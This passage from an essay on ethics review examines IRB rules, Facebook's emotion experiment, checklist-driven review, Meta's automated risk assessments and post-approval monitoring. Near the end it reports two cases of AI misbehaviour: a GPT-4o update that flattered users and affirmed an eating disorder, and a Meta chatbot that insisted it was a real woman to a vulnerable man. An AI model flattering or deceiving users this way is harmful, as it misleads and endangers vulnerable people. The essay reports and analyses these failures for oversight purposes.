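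Supporters of a veto can reasonably cite this case, since the committee's advice would have prevented much of the trouble if it had been binding. But a committee with a veto might not have used it. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal, and US boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. Telling people which comments came from a machine would also have defeated much of the study's purpose. A binding committee might therefore have approved the experiment with a few conditions, which might not have included asking the moderators first.

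## What reviewers are allowed to consider

The Zurich committee examined the Reddit experiment but had no power to stop it. American review boards can stop a study, but federal rules keep many risky activities from reaching them. Under those rules, boards are also supposed to disregard some of the possible harms of the studies they do review.

### What counts as research, a subject and a risk

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the legal definition of research as a systematic investigation that aims at generalisable knowledge, however dangerous or safe it is. A psychologist who asks 200 people harmless questions for a journal article is therefore doing research, while a surgeon who tries a risky new technique to save one patient is not.

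The distinction comes from medicine. When Congress created the national commission in 1974, it asked for a study of the boundary between research and the "accepted and routine practice of medicine", according to the notice that HHS's predecessor, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, published with the Belmont Report. Doctors adjust treatments every day and could not ask a committee each time. They are also supposed to act for their patient, whereas a researcher also wants to answer a question, and the two aims can conflict. The rule now also excludes journalism, public health surveillance, and some police and intelligence work, although all of these can hurt people.

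A human subject is a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting with them, changing their surroundings, or using private information that can readily be traced to them. Groups and institutions are therefore not subjects, and a participant's neighbours usually aren't either. Even a study of identifiable records is exempt if the researchers record nothing that would readily identify anyone, don't contact the people in the records and don't try to work out who they are.

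The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained its early exemptions in *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research* (1981). It reasoned that studies of existing records, like most surveys and interviews, normally carried little or no risk, and that exempting them would let boards concentrate on the projects that most deserved attention. The department also dropped a plan to make boards review all non-exempt research at the institutions it funded, whoever paid for the study. Nearly 100 people and organisations had commented on the plan, and most opposed it. Some thought it would intrude on academic freedom or free speech, and the department's own lawyers found no clear authority for it in the National Research Act.

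Under section 46.111(a)(2), board members may not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh.

A similar idea had appeared earlier in a dispute about welfare. Officials might charge some welfare recipients, but not others, part of their doctor's bill to learn whether the charge makes people see a doctor less often. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Secretary's Interpretation of “Subject at Risk”* (1976) declared that such a charge did not put anyone "at risk" under its regulations. The department had written the regulations with Tuskegee, psychosurgery and experiments on prisoners in mind, and had never meant them to guard against the effects of research aimed at social or economic change. This interpretation went further than the later clause because it excluded a loss that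 people would suffer during the experiment itself.

The national commission recommended the present limit in 1978. A few people told the department that the limit was unclear and should be removed, while a few others supported it. In its 1981 rule, the department kept the limit and clarified the wording, but gave hardly any argument for it. One obvious argument is that, without the limit, a board could block a study of the minimum wage because its members feared what politicians would do with the results.

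However, the clause treats the benefits and risks of a study's findings unequally. In the psychologist's study of chatbots, the board can count what the study might teach us about relieving loneliness as a benefit, but it should ignore the possibility that companies will use the same findings to make their chatbots harder to give up.

### The companion chatbot, test by test

The launch of the companion chatbot fails the first test because the company is not conducting research, so no one goes on to ask whether its two million users are human subjects or how dangerous the app is.

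The answer changes if the company behaves more like a researcher, though a board's approval becomes compulsory only in the last of these cases:

| What happens | Is it research? | Are there human subjects? | Does the Common Rule require a board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company launches the app | No | The question does not arise | No |
| It sends automatic messages to a random half of users, to decide whether to keep the feature | Arguable | Yes, if it is research | No, because the money is private |
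| It does the same, planning from the start to publish the result | Yes | Yes | No, because the money is private |
| A university partner with a federal grant analyses logs that nobody can readily trace to users | Yes | No | No |
| The university partner uses the grant to run the comparison itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The randomised comparison is hard to classify as research or product improvement because it is systematic, but the company may only want to improve its own app. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) advises boards that work to improve local processes is not typically research, but may become research if the aim is to apply the lessons more broadly. The company could argue that its comparison concerns one feature of one app. A critic could answer that the company is learning how lonely people respond to being told they are missed. Testing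 the messages on half its users brings the company closer to the legal definition of research than sending them to everyone would.

Planning to publish makes the purpose of the work clearer but does not require a board's review, because the company is still spending its own money. A journal could refuse to print the result unless a board had approved the work, but this would not affect a company that never meant to publish.

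The university partner's case depends on whether the logs are really anonymous. Someone who has confided in an app for two months has probably mentioned a town, an employer and a sister's illness, so a reader might recognise them even after the company has deleted their name. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with help from data-matching experts. Users would count as human subjects if the partner could readily identify them. Even then, the study could be exempt if the partner kept no identifying details in its own records.

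When the partner runs the comparison with federal money, its board can protect participants. It might exclude users who have recently been suicidal, or require the messages to stop if dependence rises. But it is supposed to disregard what the company will do with the findings, and it has no say over the launch. The company could learn from a reviewed study that the messages keep people using the app, then send the messages to two million customers without anyone's approval.

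### Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions

In a similar case in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows a selection of their friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then at Cornell University, to test whether people catch emotions from what their friends write.

For one week, software looked for posts containing at least one positive or negative word. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, an affected post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user, but it still appeared on the friend's own page. Comparison groups had a similar number of posts removed at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts, without reading them.

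| Posts removed from the feed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

The largest of these changes is one word in a thousand. No standardised effect exceeded 0.02, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The number of words people wrote changed more, falling by 3.3 percent among those who saw fewer positive posts. Word counts are a rough guide to mood, so the results don't establish that anyone felt noticeably worse. They also don't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, which averages over some 155,000 people in each group would hide.

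The researchers published the results in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although nobody had told users about the experiment or let them opt out. After a public outcry, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook was a private company with no obligation to follow the Common Rule. But Verma thought it "a matter of concern" that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

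Cornell had promised to protect the people its researchers studied, but its board did not review the study. According to the university's statement, quoted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results, not the data, so the board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research". The statement described the Cornell researchers' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and work on the paper, but the published paper credited all three authors with designing the research. If designing an experiment doesn't count as being engaged in it, a university researcher can plan a study that the university's board would question and have a company carry it out.

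Cornell may still have applied the rules correctly. According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study. Meyer also led a group of bioethicists who defended the study in *Nature*. In a passage quoted by the IU McKinney School of Law, they warned that "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research and feed a presumption that research is dangerous.

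The sociologist Robert Dingwall (2014), in *On the Ethics of Facebook*, thought the Facebook experiment showed that universities regulate social science too heavily. He compared it to leaving a ten-dollar bill on a park bench and watching what people do, and he doubted that such a small effect would drive anyone to suicide. That is plausible for a typical user, but Dingwall also noted that at Facebook's scale even a small effect reaches hundreds of thousands of people a day. A small harm must also reach that many people, so the experiment is quite unlike leaving a single bill on a bench.

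A former member of Facebook's data science team told a reporter that no internal board had overseen such studies, and that the team could run almost any test that didn't annoy users. By summer 2014, Facebook claimed to have a stricter process. A panel drawn from 50 of its own experts, in fields such as privacy and data security, would review research that went beyond routine product testing. The panel resembled the committee of employees that Calo had proposed a year earlier.

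The new panel's remit also had a gap, because it did not cover routine product testing. The paper presented the emotion experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually ran to improve its News Feed, so someone at the company could have called it routine, and the panel would never have seen it.

### Boards and medical AI

Boards that review AI in health care work within the same definitions. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) examined whether they were "up to the task". People were turning to them because they were a familiar way to oversee research, but the article found them struggling with AI in both companies and universities, and recommended adapting them. Part of the difficulty is that committees lack the training to assess AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute has complained, but training would not help with projects that never reach a board.

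Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will suddenly get worse. A company develops it from old medical records that nobody can readily trace to patients, so this doesn't count as research on human subjects. The hospital installs the software to improve its own care, which doesn't usually count as research either. Nobody is required to ask an ethics board about either step. If the predictions are less accurate for Black patients because the records contained few of them, those patients may get help too late.

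Newer guidance improves the questions boards ask but doesn't change which projects they must review. A task force from universities, hospitals, drug companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research helped the MRCT Center write its 2025 framework. Under the framework, reviewers first ask whether a project is research and whether it involves human participants. If either answer is no, review by a board is "not generally required". If both answers are yes, they check how the developers validated the system, how well its data represent different groups, whether it could identify people, and how much control humans keep over it. The framework also warns that a board may not get complete information about a company's proprietary system and may need outside experts. A board that followed this advice could review the hospital's software well, but only if someone decided to run a trial of it.

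### Harm to people who never took part

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that boards identify and reduce risks to people outside a study as well as to its participants. The federal rules hardly mention such people, even though the Tuskegee study, which did most to bring the rules about, harmed some of them. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 of the participants' wives, 17 of their children and two of their grandchildren, who had all probably caught syphilis as a result of the study.

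The committee wanted to limit this wider duty. Boards should consider only risks greater than those of daily life, and should ask how likely, serious and foreseeable each harm is and how directly it follows from the research, which the committee calls "causal proximity". In the committee's example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders could directly stigmatise their families, so a board should consider that harm. The study could also lead the authorities to put such families under surveillance, but this depends on later political decisions, so the board should leave it out.

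The companion chatbot could directly harm people who have never used it. Users will tell it about a partner's affair or a colleague's illness, and a leak would expose people who never agreed to share that information. SACHRP's approach would cover these people, but probably not a husband whose wife spends every evening with the app. The committee concludes that the effects of an operation with a long recovery on patients' families are too indirect for a board to consider, because they depend on each family's circumstances.

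This test suits a small study better than a mass product. Suppose the app breaks up the relationship of one user in 1,000. We would expect 0.2 such cases among the psychologist's 200 participants, so a board could fairly call the harm speculative. We would expect 2,000 among two million users. The company could not predict which couples would separate, but if it knew the rate, it could be confident that many would.

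SACHRP also acknowledges that research on anonymous data can harm whole groups through its findings, even though it falls outside the boards' remit. It leaves sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors to address these harms. A product launch may involve no journal editor, and one company may be the sponsor, the institution and the researcher.

### Neither a standard nor a mandate

Harms to outsiders are harder to judge than harms to participants. A participant can help the board decide whether embarrassing questions are acceptable, by reading the consent form and declining if they are not. A user's husband gets no form, and nobody can sign one on behalf of lonely people in general. Reviewers would have to decide for them and guess how people's habits will change, when even the company doesn't know how many users will become dependent.

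Better forecasts would not remove the disagreement. Even if reviewers knew that the app would reduce demand for human counsellors by a tenth, one might count the lost jobs as a harm while another might count the cheaper help as a benefit, and no obvious further fact would settle the matter.

Opponents of a wider remit can therefore argue that a board has no standard for judging society's interest. One person who commented on the 1981 rule worried that even the narrower comparison of risks and benefits required a value judgement that different boards would make differently. Boards would probably disagree more if they also had to judge how machine companions might change friendship. Boards also lack a mandate for such decisions, since their members are not elected. A reviewer who found the idea of machine companions distasteful could vote against the app and claim to be protecting society.

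Supporters have a good reply to the first half of this argument. A board already judges society's interest when it decides that knowledge is important enough to justify a risk. The long-range effects clause lets it count society's gains but not its losses. Boards could be consistent by ignoring the gains too, but then they would have to refuse most early drug trials on healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from taking part. And if reviewers may not consider harm to outsiders, only the company deploying the AI will weigh that harm before launch, and the company profits from going ahead.

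This shows that boards can't avoid such judgements altogether, but not that they make them well or have the authority to stop a popular product because of its effects on people who don't use it. Stanford's panel does discuss risks to society, but it advises a university institute on research grants.

### A written list of harms

A legislature could supply some of the missing authority by listing the harms that reviewers may consider. For companion apps, the list might look like this:

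| Harm in scope | Who suffers it | Evidence reviewers could request |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or serious self-harm | Users | Tests of the crisis line |
| Dependence that people want to end but cannot | Users | Surveys from a small first release |
| Harm from use by children | Children who get past the age check | Attempts by testers to sign up as children |
| Exposure of private facts | People whom users talk about | Rules on who can read conversations and how long the company keeps them |
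| Much weaker protection for one group | For example, users who write in Spanish | Test results for each language |

Reviewers could not consider the marriage rate, the demand for counsellors or whether it is degrading to befriend a machine. They could refuse an app only because of a listed harm, which they would have to name. The company would know in advance what evidence to collect.

Sahoo and colleagues limit their proposed veto in a similar way. SACHRP has started such a list for research, with 15 examples of how studies can harm people who are not in them. These include a vaccine trial that could infect a participant's family and a study of credit scores that could stigmatise poorer applicants for medical training.

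Reviewers with a list of harms would still have to decide how much dependence is acceptable for a given amount of relief from loneliness, but they would at least be arguing about harms that an elected body had asked them to consider.

The list will also miss some harms, especially with a new kind of product. Reviewers could publish a warning about an unlisted harm and send it to the legislature, but they could not refuse the product because of it. Sometimes a company would then release a product despite a danger the reviewers had seen. Letting reviewers refuse products for unlisted harms would avoid this, but it would also let them refuse a product for almost any reason.

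## When judgement is replaced by checklists

A written list of harms would stop reviewers from refusing an app for any reason they liked, but reviewers could also come to treat it as a checklist. A reviewer with many deployment plans to finish and a close deadline may check that each plan has an entry under "dependence" without judging whether the entry is adequate. Many research ethics boards have moved toward this kind of review, for reasons that would also apply to a board for AI.

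### Three minutes per study

The simplest reason checklists replace judgement is the number of studies boards review. Bell and colleagues divided boards into ten groups by how many reviews they did in a year, and asked the chairs about the time spent in meetings. The full board discussed a new study for an average of 21.3 minutes in the least busy group and 3 minutes in the busiest. Those 3 minutes were less than the least busy boards spent on an expedited review.

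These figures come from chairs' reports for about 1995. Even then, 21 minutes was unusual, because only the two least busy groups averaged more than ten. The busiest tenth of boards did 37 percent of all reviews, so short discussions affected a large share of research. One member praised a board as "very efficient" for reviewing about 40 studies a month in less than two hours, which is under three minutes each.

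Meeting time leaves out the reading that people do beforehand, and the gap in total effort was smaller:

| Average for each new study | Least busy boards | Busiest boards |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion by the full board | 21.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Work by everyone involved | 14.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Work by board members | about 7 hours | about 1.8 hours |
| Work by administrative staff | about 1 hour | about 3.5 hours |

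The last two rows are rough because Bell and colleagues had to estimate how members and staff divided their time among tasks. Some of the time saving was probably harmless, since staff can return incomplete applications before members spend time on them, and busy boards put more of their studies through the lighter levels of review. But the busiest boards had about 20 members, so three minutes gives each member nine seconds to speak, and the board can hardly do more than confirm a decision.

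### How compliance staff took over

The sociologist Sarah Babb joined Boston College's board in 2009 and worried about having to master the regulations. She recalls in *Regulating Human Research* that paid staff did this for the members. Staff also used the procedure for exempt studies to approve her application to do the research for the book.

Babb argues that fear of sanctions drove the change. Until the late 1990s, professors typically ran the boards with the help of one clerk, and often paid little attention to the letter of the rules. Federal regulators then began the crackdown that Whitney also blames for the boards' caution. They punished institutions for breaking the rules without fully defining compliance. Universities responded by adopting the strictest reading of the rules and hiring professionals to apply it. By 2007, more than half of the offices in one survey had at least three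 full-time staff.

Inspectors concentrate on procedure because they have no power to set ethical precedents, so a university protects itself by keeping thorough records. In 2008 the Office of Research Oversight at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, gave the department's facilities its *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Checklist*, a form for checking their own compliance. Such records are expensive, and universities looked for ways to produce them faster. One unintended result Babb lists is "goal displacement," in which people start to pursue the procedure instead of its purpose.

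The pattern of hiring supports Babb's argument, which draws on interviews with more than fifty people. Offices grew fastest at institutions with a lot of federally funded biomedical research, and much more slowly at liberal arts colleges, which had little federal money to lose. However, the large research institutions also had the most studies to review, and staff were already doing half the work at the busiest boards in 1995, before the crackdown. The workload probably began the change, and fear of sanctions then led universities to give staff more of the decisions.

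Paid staff do not have to displace the members. Edward Dove, who reviewed Babb's book for Jotwell, studied the UK health service's ethics committees and found that professional staff were crucial there too, but that the members still played the central role.

### Why consent forms get so much attention

Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten academic medical centres and compared the discussions with the criteria in the Common Rule. According to *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), boards discussed consent in 98 percent of the 104 reviews. They discussed the balance of risks and benefits much less often, although weighing it is arguably the main reason to have a board. Only 13 applications dealt with it adequately, and boards discussed it in 39 of the other 91 cases. In the remaining 52, half of all the reviews, the application didn't deal with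 it adequately and the board didn't discuss it.

Fair selection of participants also got little attention. Half of the applications dealt with it adequately, and boards raised it in only 40 percent of the rest. Some researchers had excluded every vulnerable group without explaining why, and boards often did not object. Such exclusions can leave those groups without evidence about a treatment they need, even though they may look cautious.

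The Common Rule may partly explain why checklists replace judgement, because a member can find an item missing from a consent form in a minute, whereas judging whether a risk is reasonable takes argument. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that boards requested changes to the consent document in 88 percent of the cases where they discussed it, but that they also often asked researchers to change the design of a study.

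Lidz thought the board discussions were thoughtful and serious, but that they "just sometimes don't cover everything". Lidz suggested that the chair use a checklist to make sure the board had discussed and decided each criterion before moving on.

### Studies in the wrong pile

Forms matter most when they determine how much scrutiny a study gets. If a university wrongly treats a study as exempt, the full board never discusses it.

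Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, measured how often this sorting goes wrong in the Veterans Affairs system. They determined the correct level of review for 313 approved protocols using OHRP's decision charts, which lead the user through a series of questions about the study, and compared it with the level each protocol had received.

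The two matched for 97.8 percent of the 140 studies that had gone to the full board, 93.8 percent of the 113 that had received expedited review, and 75 percent of the 60 that had been exempt. Ten of the exempt studies should have had more scrutiny, six by expedited review and four by the full board. Because the sample is so small, the true share of exempt studies that needed more scrutiny could plausibly be from 8 to 29 percent.

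About 8 percent of all the studies were assigned to the wrong level of review, and how much that matters depends on the direction of the mistake. Sending a study to the full board unnecessarily only takes extra time, but giving a study too little review can expose people to risks that no board has considered. In the 1990s many boards preferred to give too much review. Bell and colleagues found that between 25 and 77 percent of boards, depending on their workload and the type of study, routinely gave low-risk research more review than the regulations required.

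Hall and colleagues found people's mistakes by using charts that are themselves a kind of checklist. The mistakes are therefore a reason to have a second person check the studies that the first excused from review, not to sort them by intuition.

### Ethics forms at an AI conference

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, must attach a completed checklist, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. Most questions in the 2025 version concern scientific practice, such as whether the paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the experiments. On ethics, authors must state whether they discuss possible harm to society, whether they have safeguards for releasing a model that is easy to misuse, and whether a board approved any research on people. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification.

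Honestly answering "no" on the checklist does not by itself get a paper rejected, so authors have less reason to lie. But they can satisfy the question about harm with two sentences that would fit almost any paper in their field. Reviewers provide better protection because they read the answers alongside the paper and can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers. By then, however, the researchers have finished the work and may already have posted it online.

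### Meta's instant decisions

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went much further. Its staff had previously assessed new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* described internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and how the team had to address them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had done so.

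Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed the company considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true, because a change in a sensitive area can be minor, such as moving a button on a teenager's account. Deciding which changes are minor is the difficult part. According to the documents, a person could review a project that raised new risks or whose team wanted more advice, but the product team would decide whether to request that review.

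Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Researchers, by contrast, are not supposed to exempt their own studies from ethics review.

Meta has since reduced the number of people available for the hard cases. In October, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company had cut jobs in its risk organisation because technology could do the routine work. The cuts reportedly affected more than 100 people (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). People Matters reported that Meta's compliance chief again promised human judgement for "novel and complex issues". If automation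 really removed the routine work, Meta could have kept the same staff and given each unusual project more time, but it took at least some of the gain as savings.

Meta has also automated part of a different kind of review, moderating users' posts. AI was doing half of this work by June 2026, and Meta planned to increase the share, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

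In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Calli Schroeder and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy advocacy group EPIC argue that AI is the wrong tool for assessing risk. They say that a model trained on Meta's past decisions will copy the company's low standards, and that AI cannot identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. The first point is a good one. The second is too strong, since a capable model that reads the whole plan may well notice a danger the product team has missed, and it isn't rushed by other work. Human reviewers are no guarantee either, as Meta's staff had approved standards that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. But an AI reviewer that sees only a questionnaire depends on what the product team chose to write in it, and so does an audit that rereads the same answers.

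### What a form can settle

Forms are fast, they put the same questions to everyone, and they leave a record that an outsider can check. They also catch omissions, which was Lidz's reason for wanting one. A board can combine them with judgement. At Mahidol University in Thailand, members get a checklist of ethical issues and also an open-ended form for commenting on each part of the protocol, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*

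Forms can even give a committee more time to think. Suppose a deployment board receives 1,000 plans a year and has 100 hours for meetings. If it divides that time equally, each plan gets six minutes. If it can decide 900 of them from forms alone, it can spend an hour on each of the other 100.

That is a large improvement if the 100 plans sent to the committee are the ones that need it. In the Veterans Affairs study, four of the 60 exempt protocols had needed the full board. At the same rate, 60 of the 900 plans decided by the form alone would have needed the committee but never reached it. A checklist therefore helps if unusual cases still reach people with the time to examine them and the authority to stop them, but otherwise it only makes those cases easier to overlook.

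The plan for the companion chatbot contains questions of both kinds:

| A form can settle | A form cannot settle |
|---|---|
| Does the crisis line appear in every language the app supports? | Do the automatic messages comfort lonely people or take advantage of them? |
| Who can read the conversations, and how long does the company keep them? | Is the failure rate at which the company will withdraw the app low enough? |
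| Has the company named someone who can withdraw the app? | Could the app cause a serious harm that nobody has listed? |

Testers or auditors would still have to check that the answers in the first column are true, and even a true answer can mislead. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that exchanged romantic messages with a man who had cognitive difficulties. The chat displayed a notice that he was talking to an AI, so a product team could truthfully have ticked the box for disclosure, but the notice scrolled off the screen after a few messages. The chatbot insisted it was a real woman and suggested meeting in New York, and the man died after a fall on his way there. It is not clear what review the chatbot went through, but anyone who talked to it for ten minutes could have seen the notice disappear.

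Under a system like Meta's, the companion company's product team might describe the automatic messages as "notifications", which thousands of apps send, and get an immediate decision. To prevent this, the board could require human review of any plan that meets a condition the team can't easily disguise, such as storing intimate conversations or contacting people who have stopped using the app. The reviewer should work outside the product team, have several days to use the app, and be able to delay the launch. The board should also give the same review to a random sample of the plans its form has cleared, because otherwise it would not know how many were cleared wrongly.

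## What happens after approval

Even a reviewer who spends several days using the companion chatbot sees only that week's version. If the company changes the app every two weeks, an annual review would look at it once for every 26 changes. Studies on people also change after approval, though usually more slowly. Research boards monitor them mainly by reading researchers' progress reports, requests to amend the approved plan, and reports of unexpected harm.

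### Ninety-one items in one meeting

For *Their Role in Reviewing Approved Research* (1998), staff of the HHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, spoke to representatives of about 75 boards and visited six large academic health centres. A typical meeting at those centres lasted two and a half hours. The average agenda held 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm, which left about 100 seconds for each item.

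Boards often gave annual reviews whatever time was left in their meetings. One board approved several in the last 15 minutes, relying on what staff and a single member had read beforehand. Some members regarded the annual reports as the staff's job and hardly looked at them.

Research ethics boards received too many reports of harm, about 200 a month at one board. To limit their legal liability, companies running large trials reported almost everything, but they seldom said how many patients were in the trial. Three strokes might be a reason to stop a trial of 50 patients, but in a trial of 5,000 they might be fewer than doctors would expect anyway. An official at one board counted 53 reports across its last two meetings, and none had led to any change.

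The boards rarely visited research sites, so they depended on researchers to tell them when a study had departed from its plan. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, the inspector general had found problems with continuing review in every case. One device had been implanted in three times the approved number of people, and one project had continued for six weeks after the board suspended it.

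Many board members did not want to police their colleagues. "We are not watchdogs," one told the inspector general. Associations representing board staff and medical colleges warned that closer monitoring could damage researchers' trust in the boards, according to the inspector general's summary report, *A Time for Reform* (1998). The worry is fair, since researchers who expect punishment may report fewer problems, but trust did not prevent the failures in the device trials.

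The inspector general did not claim that abuse was widespread, and the centres visited were unusually busy. Little changed at first, and two years later Grob (2000), in *Protecting Human Subjects*, told Congress that the department had enacted few of the recommended reforms.

Some boards now check approved studies more closely. Of the 11 boards that GAO questioned for its 2023 report, 10 arranged visits when they had a specific concern, and 6 also made routine visits. However, four of those six belonged to research institutions, and they made no routine visits for studies they reviewed on behalf of other institutions. The rule requiring a single board for multi-site studies makes it more common for boards to review other institutions' studies, so it can leave a study under a board that never visits it.

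### Fewer annual reviews since 2018

The 2018 Requirements ended mandatory continuing review for most studies that qualify for expedited review, and for studies in which researchers have finished with participants and are only analysing data or collecting results from ordinary medical care. A board can still require a yearly review, but it must record why if the study is eligible for expedited review.

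The agencies wanted to reduce work that added little protection. About 120 public comments addressed the change, and about 95 supported it, according to the Federal Register (2017). Supporters said it would reduce the boards' workload without making participants less safe. About 15 opponents said the yearly review let an institution reconsider a study's risks and notice changes that nobody had approved. The agencies had first proposed that researchers confirm each year that nothing important had changed, but they dropped this after commenters said the confirmation would use up the time saved.

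Given what the inspector general saw, participants probably lost little when boards stopped renewing approval of low-risk studies each year at the end of long meetings. Researchers must still report problems and ask the board before changing anything. But if a researcher adds questions about suicide to a harmless survey and forgets to ask, the board may now never find out. WCG's *Overview of Continuing Review Activities and Required Reports* explains that the FDA still requires yearly review for the trials it regulates.

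### Who checks the boards

Two federal agencies inspect the roughly 2,300 American boards. GAO's figures for fiscal years 2010 to 2021 show how differently they work:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Inspectors watch a board meeting | No | Yes |
| Boards ordered to restrict their work | 8 | None |

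Most of OHRP's inspections followed a complaint or another specific concern. It aims to do only three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 410 years to visit all 1,641 organisations whose boards it oversees. OHRP found that boards had broken the rules in 52 percent of its 29 routine inspections, though these are too few to draw strong conclusions from about boards in general. When the FDA sent formal warnings, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

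The FDA has since calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times what it does now. According to GAO's update on its recommendations, the FDA instead plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, because they review about half of the research it regulates but had made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection.

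OHRP has meanwhile lost most of its staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says it fell to about 10 people in the spring of 2025, from about 40 at full strength. The government also abolished SACHRP, the committee that had advised on how to measure the boards' effectiveness. SACHRP had also recently produced guidance on AI in research, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted. In July the office lost its director, Molly Klote. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged funding for a study of parts of the 2018 Requirements.

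Ten people cannot investigate much. In 2021 OHRP learned of a suicide in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, and found problems throughout the institute's ethics review. In a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the former head of compliance estimated that this case took 60 to 70 percent of her team's time. HHS maintains that the office "remains fully engaged and capable", according to Puresource News, but in December 2025 it told GAO that staff cuts would slow work on choosing which boards to inspect. The rules may also loosen further. Gill (2026) reported in September, in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, that HHS had given notice of a deregulatory revision of the Common Rule.

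### A separate committee for the results

In large medical trials, a separate group of independent experts does much of the monitoring. This group, called a data and safety monitoring board or data monitoring committee, examines a trial's results as they accumulate. Trial sponsors have used such committees since the 1960s, according to RAPS's *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*. Members usually include statisticians and specialists in the disease, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient advocate. Their main task is to recommend whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop the trial, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains.

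In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, because knowing could change how they behave or describe symptoms and so distort the results. Someone still has to compare the groups while the trial is running, which is one reason for using a separate committee.

Another reason is that a review board at one hospital sees too little of a large trial. Suppose a trial enrols 100 patients at each of 40 hospitals and gives half of them a drug that raises the risk of death from 1 to 2 percent. We would expect 40 deaths among the 2,000 patients on the drug and 20 among the other 2,000. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But each hospital would see one or two deaths, and its board would not know which patients had taken the drug.

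The work also requires statistical expertise that most review boards lack. If a committee tests a useless drug once, at the conventional 5 percent level, it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the drug has an effect. If it repeats the test five times at equal intervals as the data come in, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Committees therefore agree on stopping rules in advance, often requiring very strong evidence to stop a trial early.

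The inspector general found that monitoring committees rarely passed their findings to the review boards, so the boards had the power to suspend a study but often lacked the information to decide whether they should. An AI developer could repeat this mistake if its monitoring staff saw that a system was causing harm but didn't tell the people who had approved its release.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the affair, cites an example reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

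OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a rating based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the new rating probably rewarded flattery and weakened the influence of the rating that had limited it. Changes to the model's memory and its data may also have contributed to the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

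The company then tested the combined model in several ways:

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Experienced staff talking to the model | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| A specific test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

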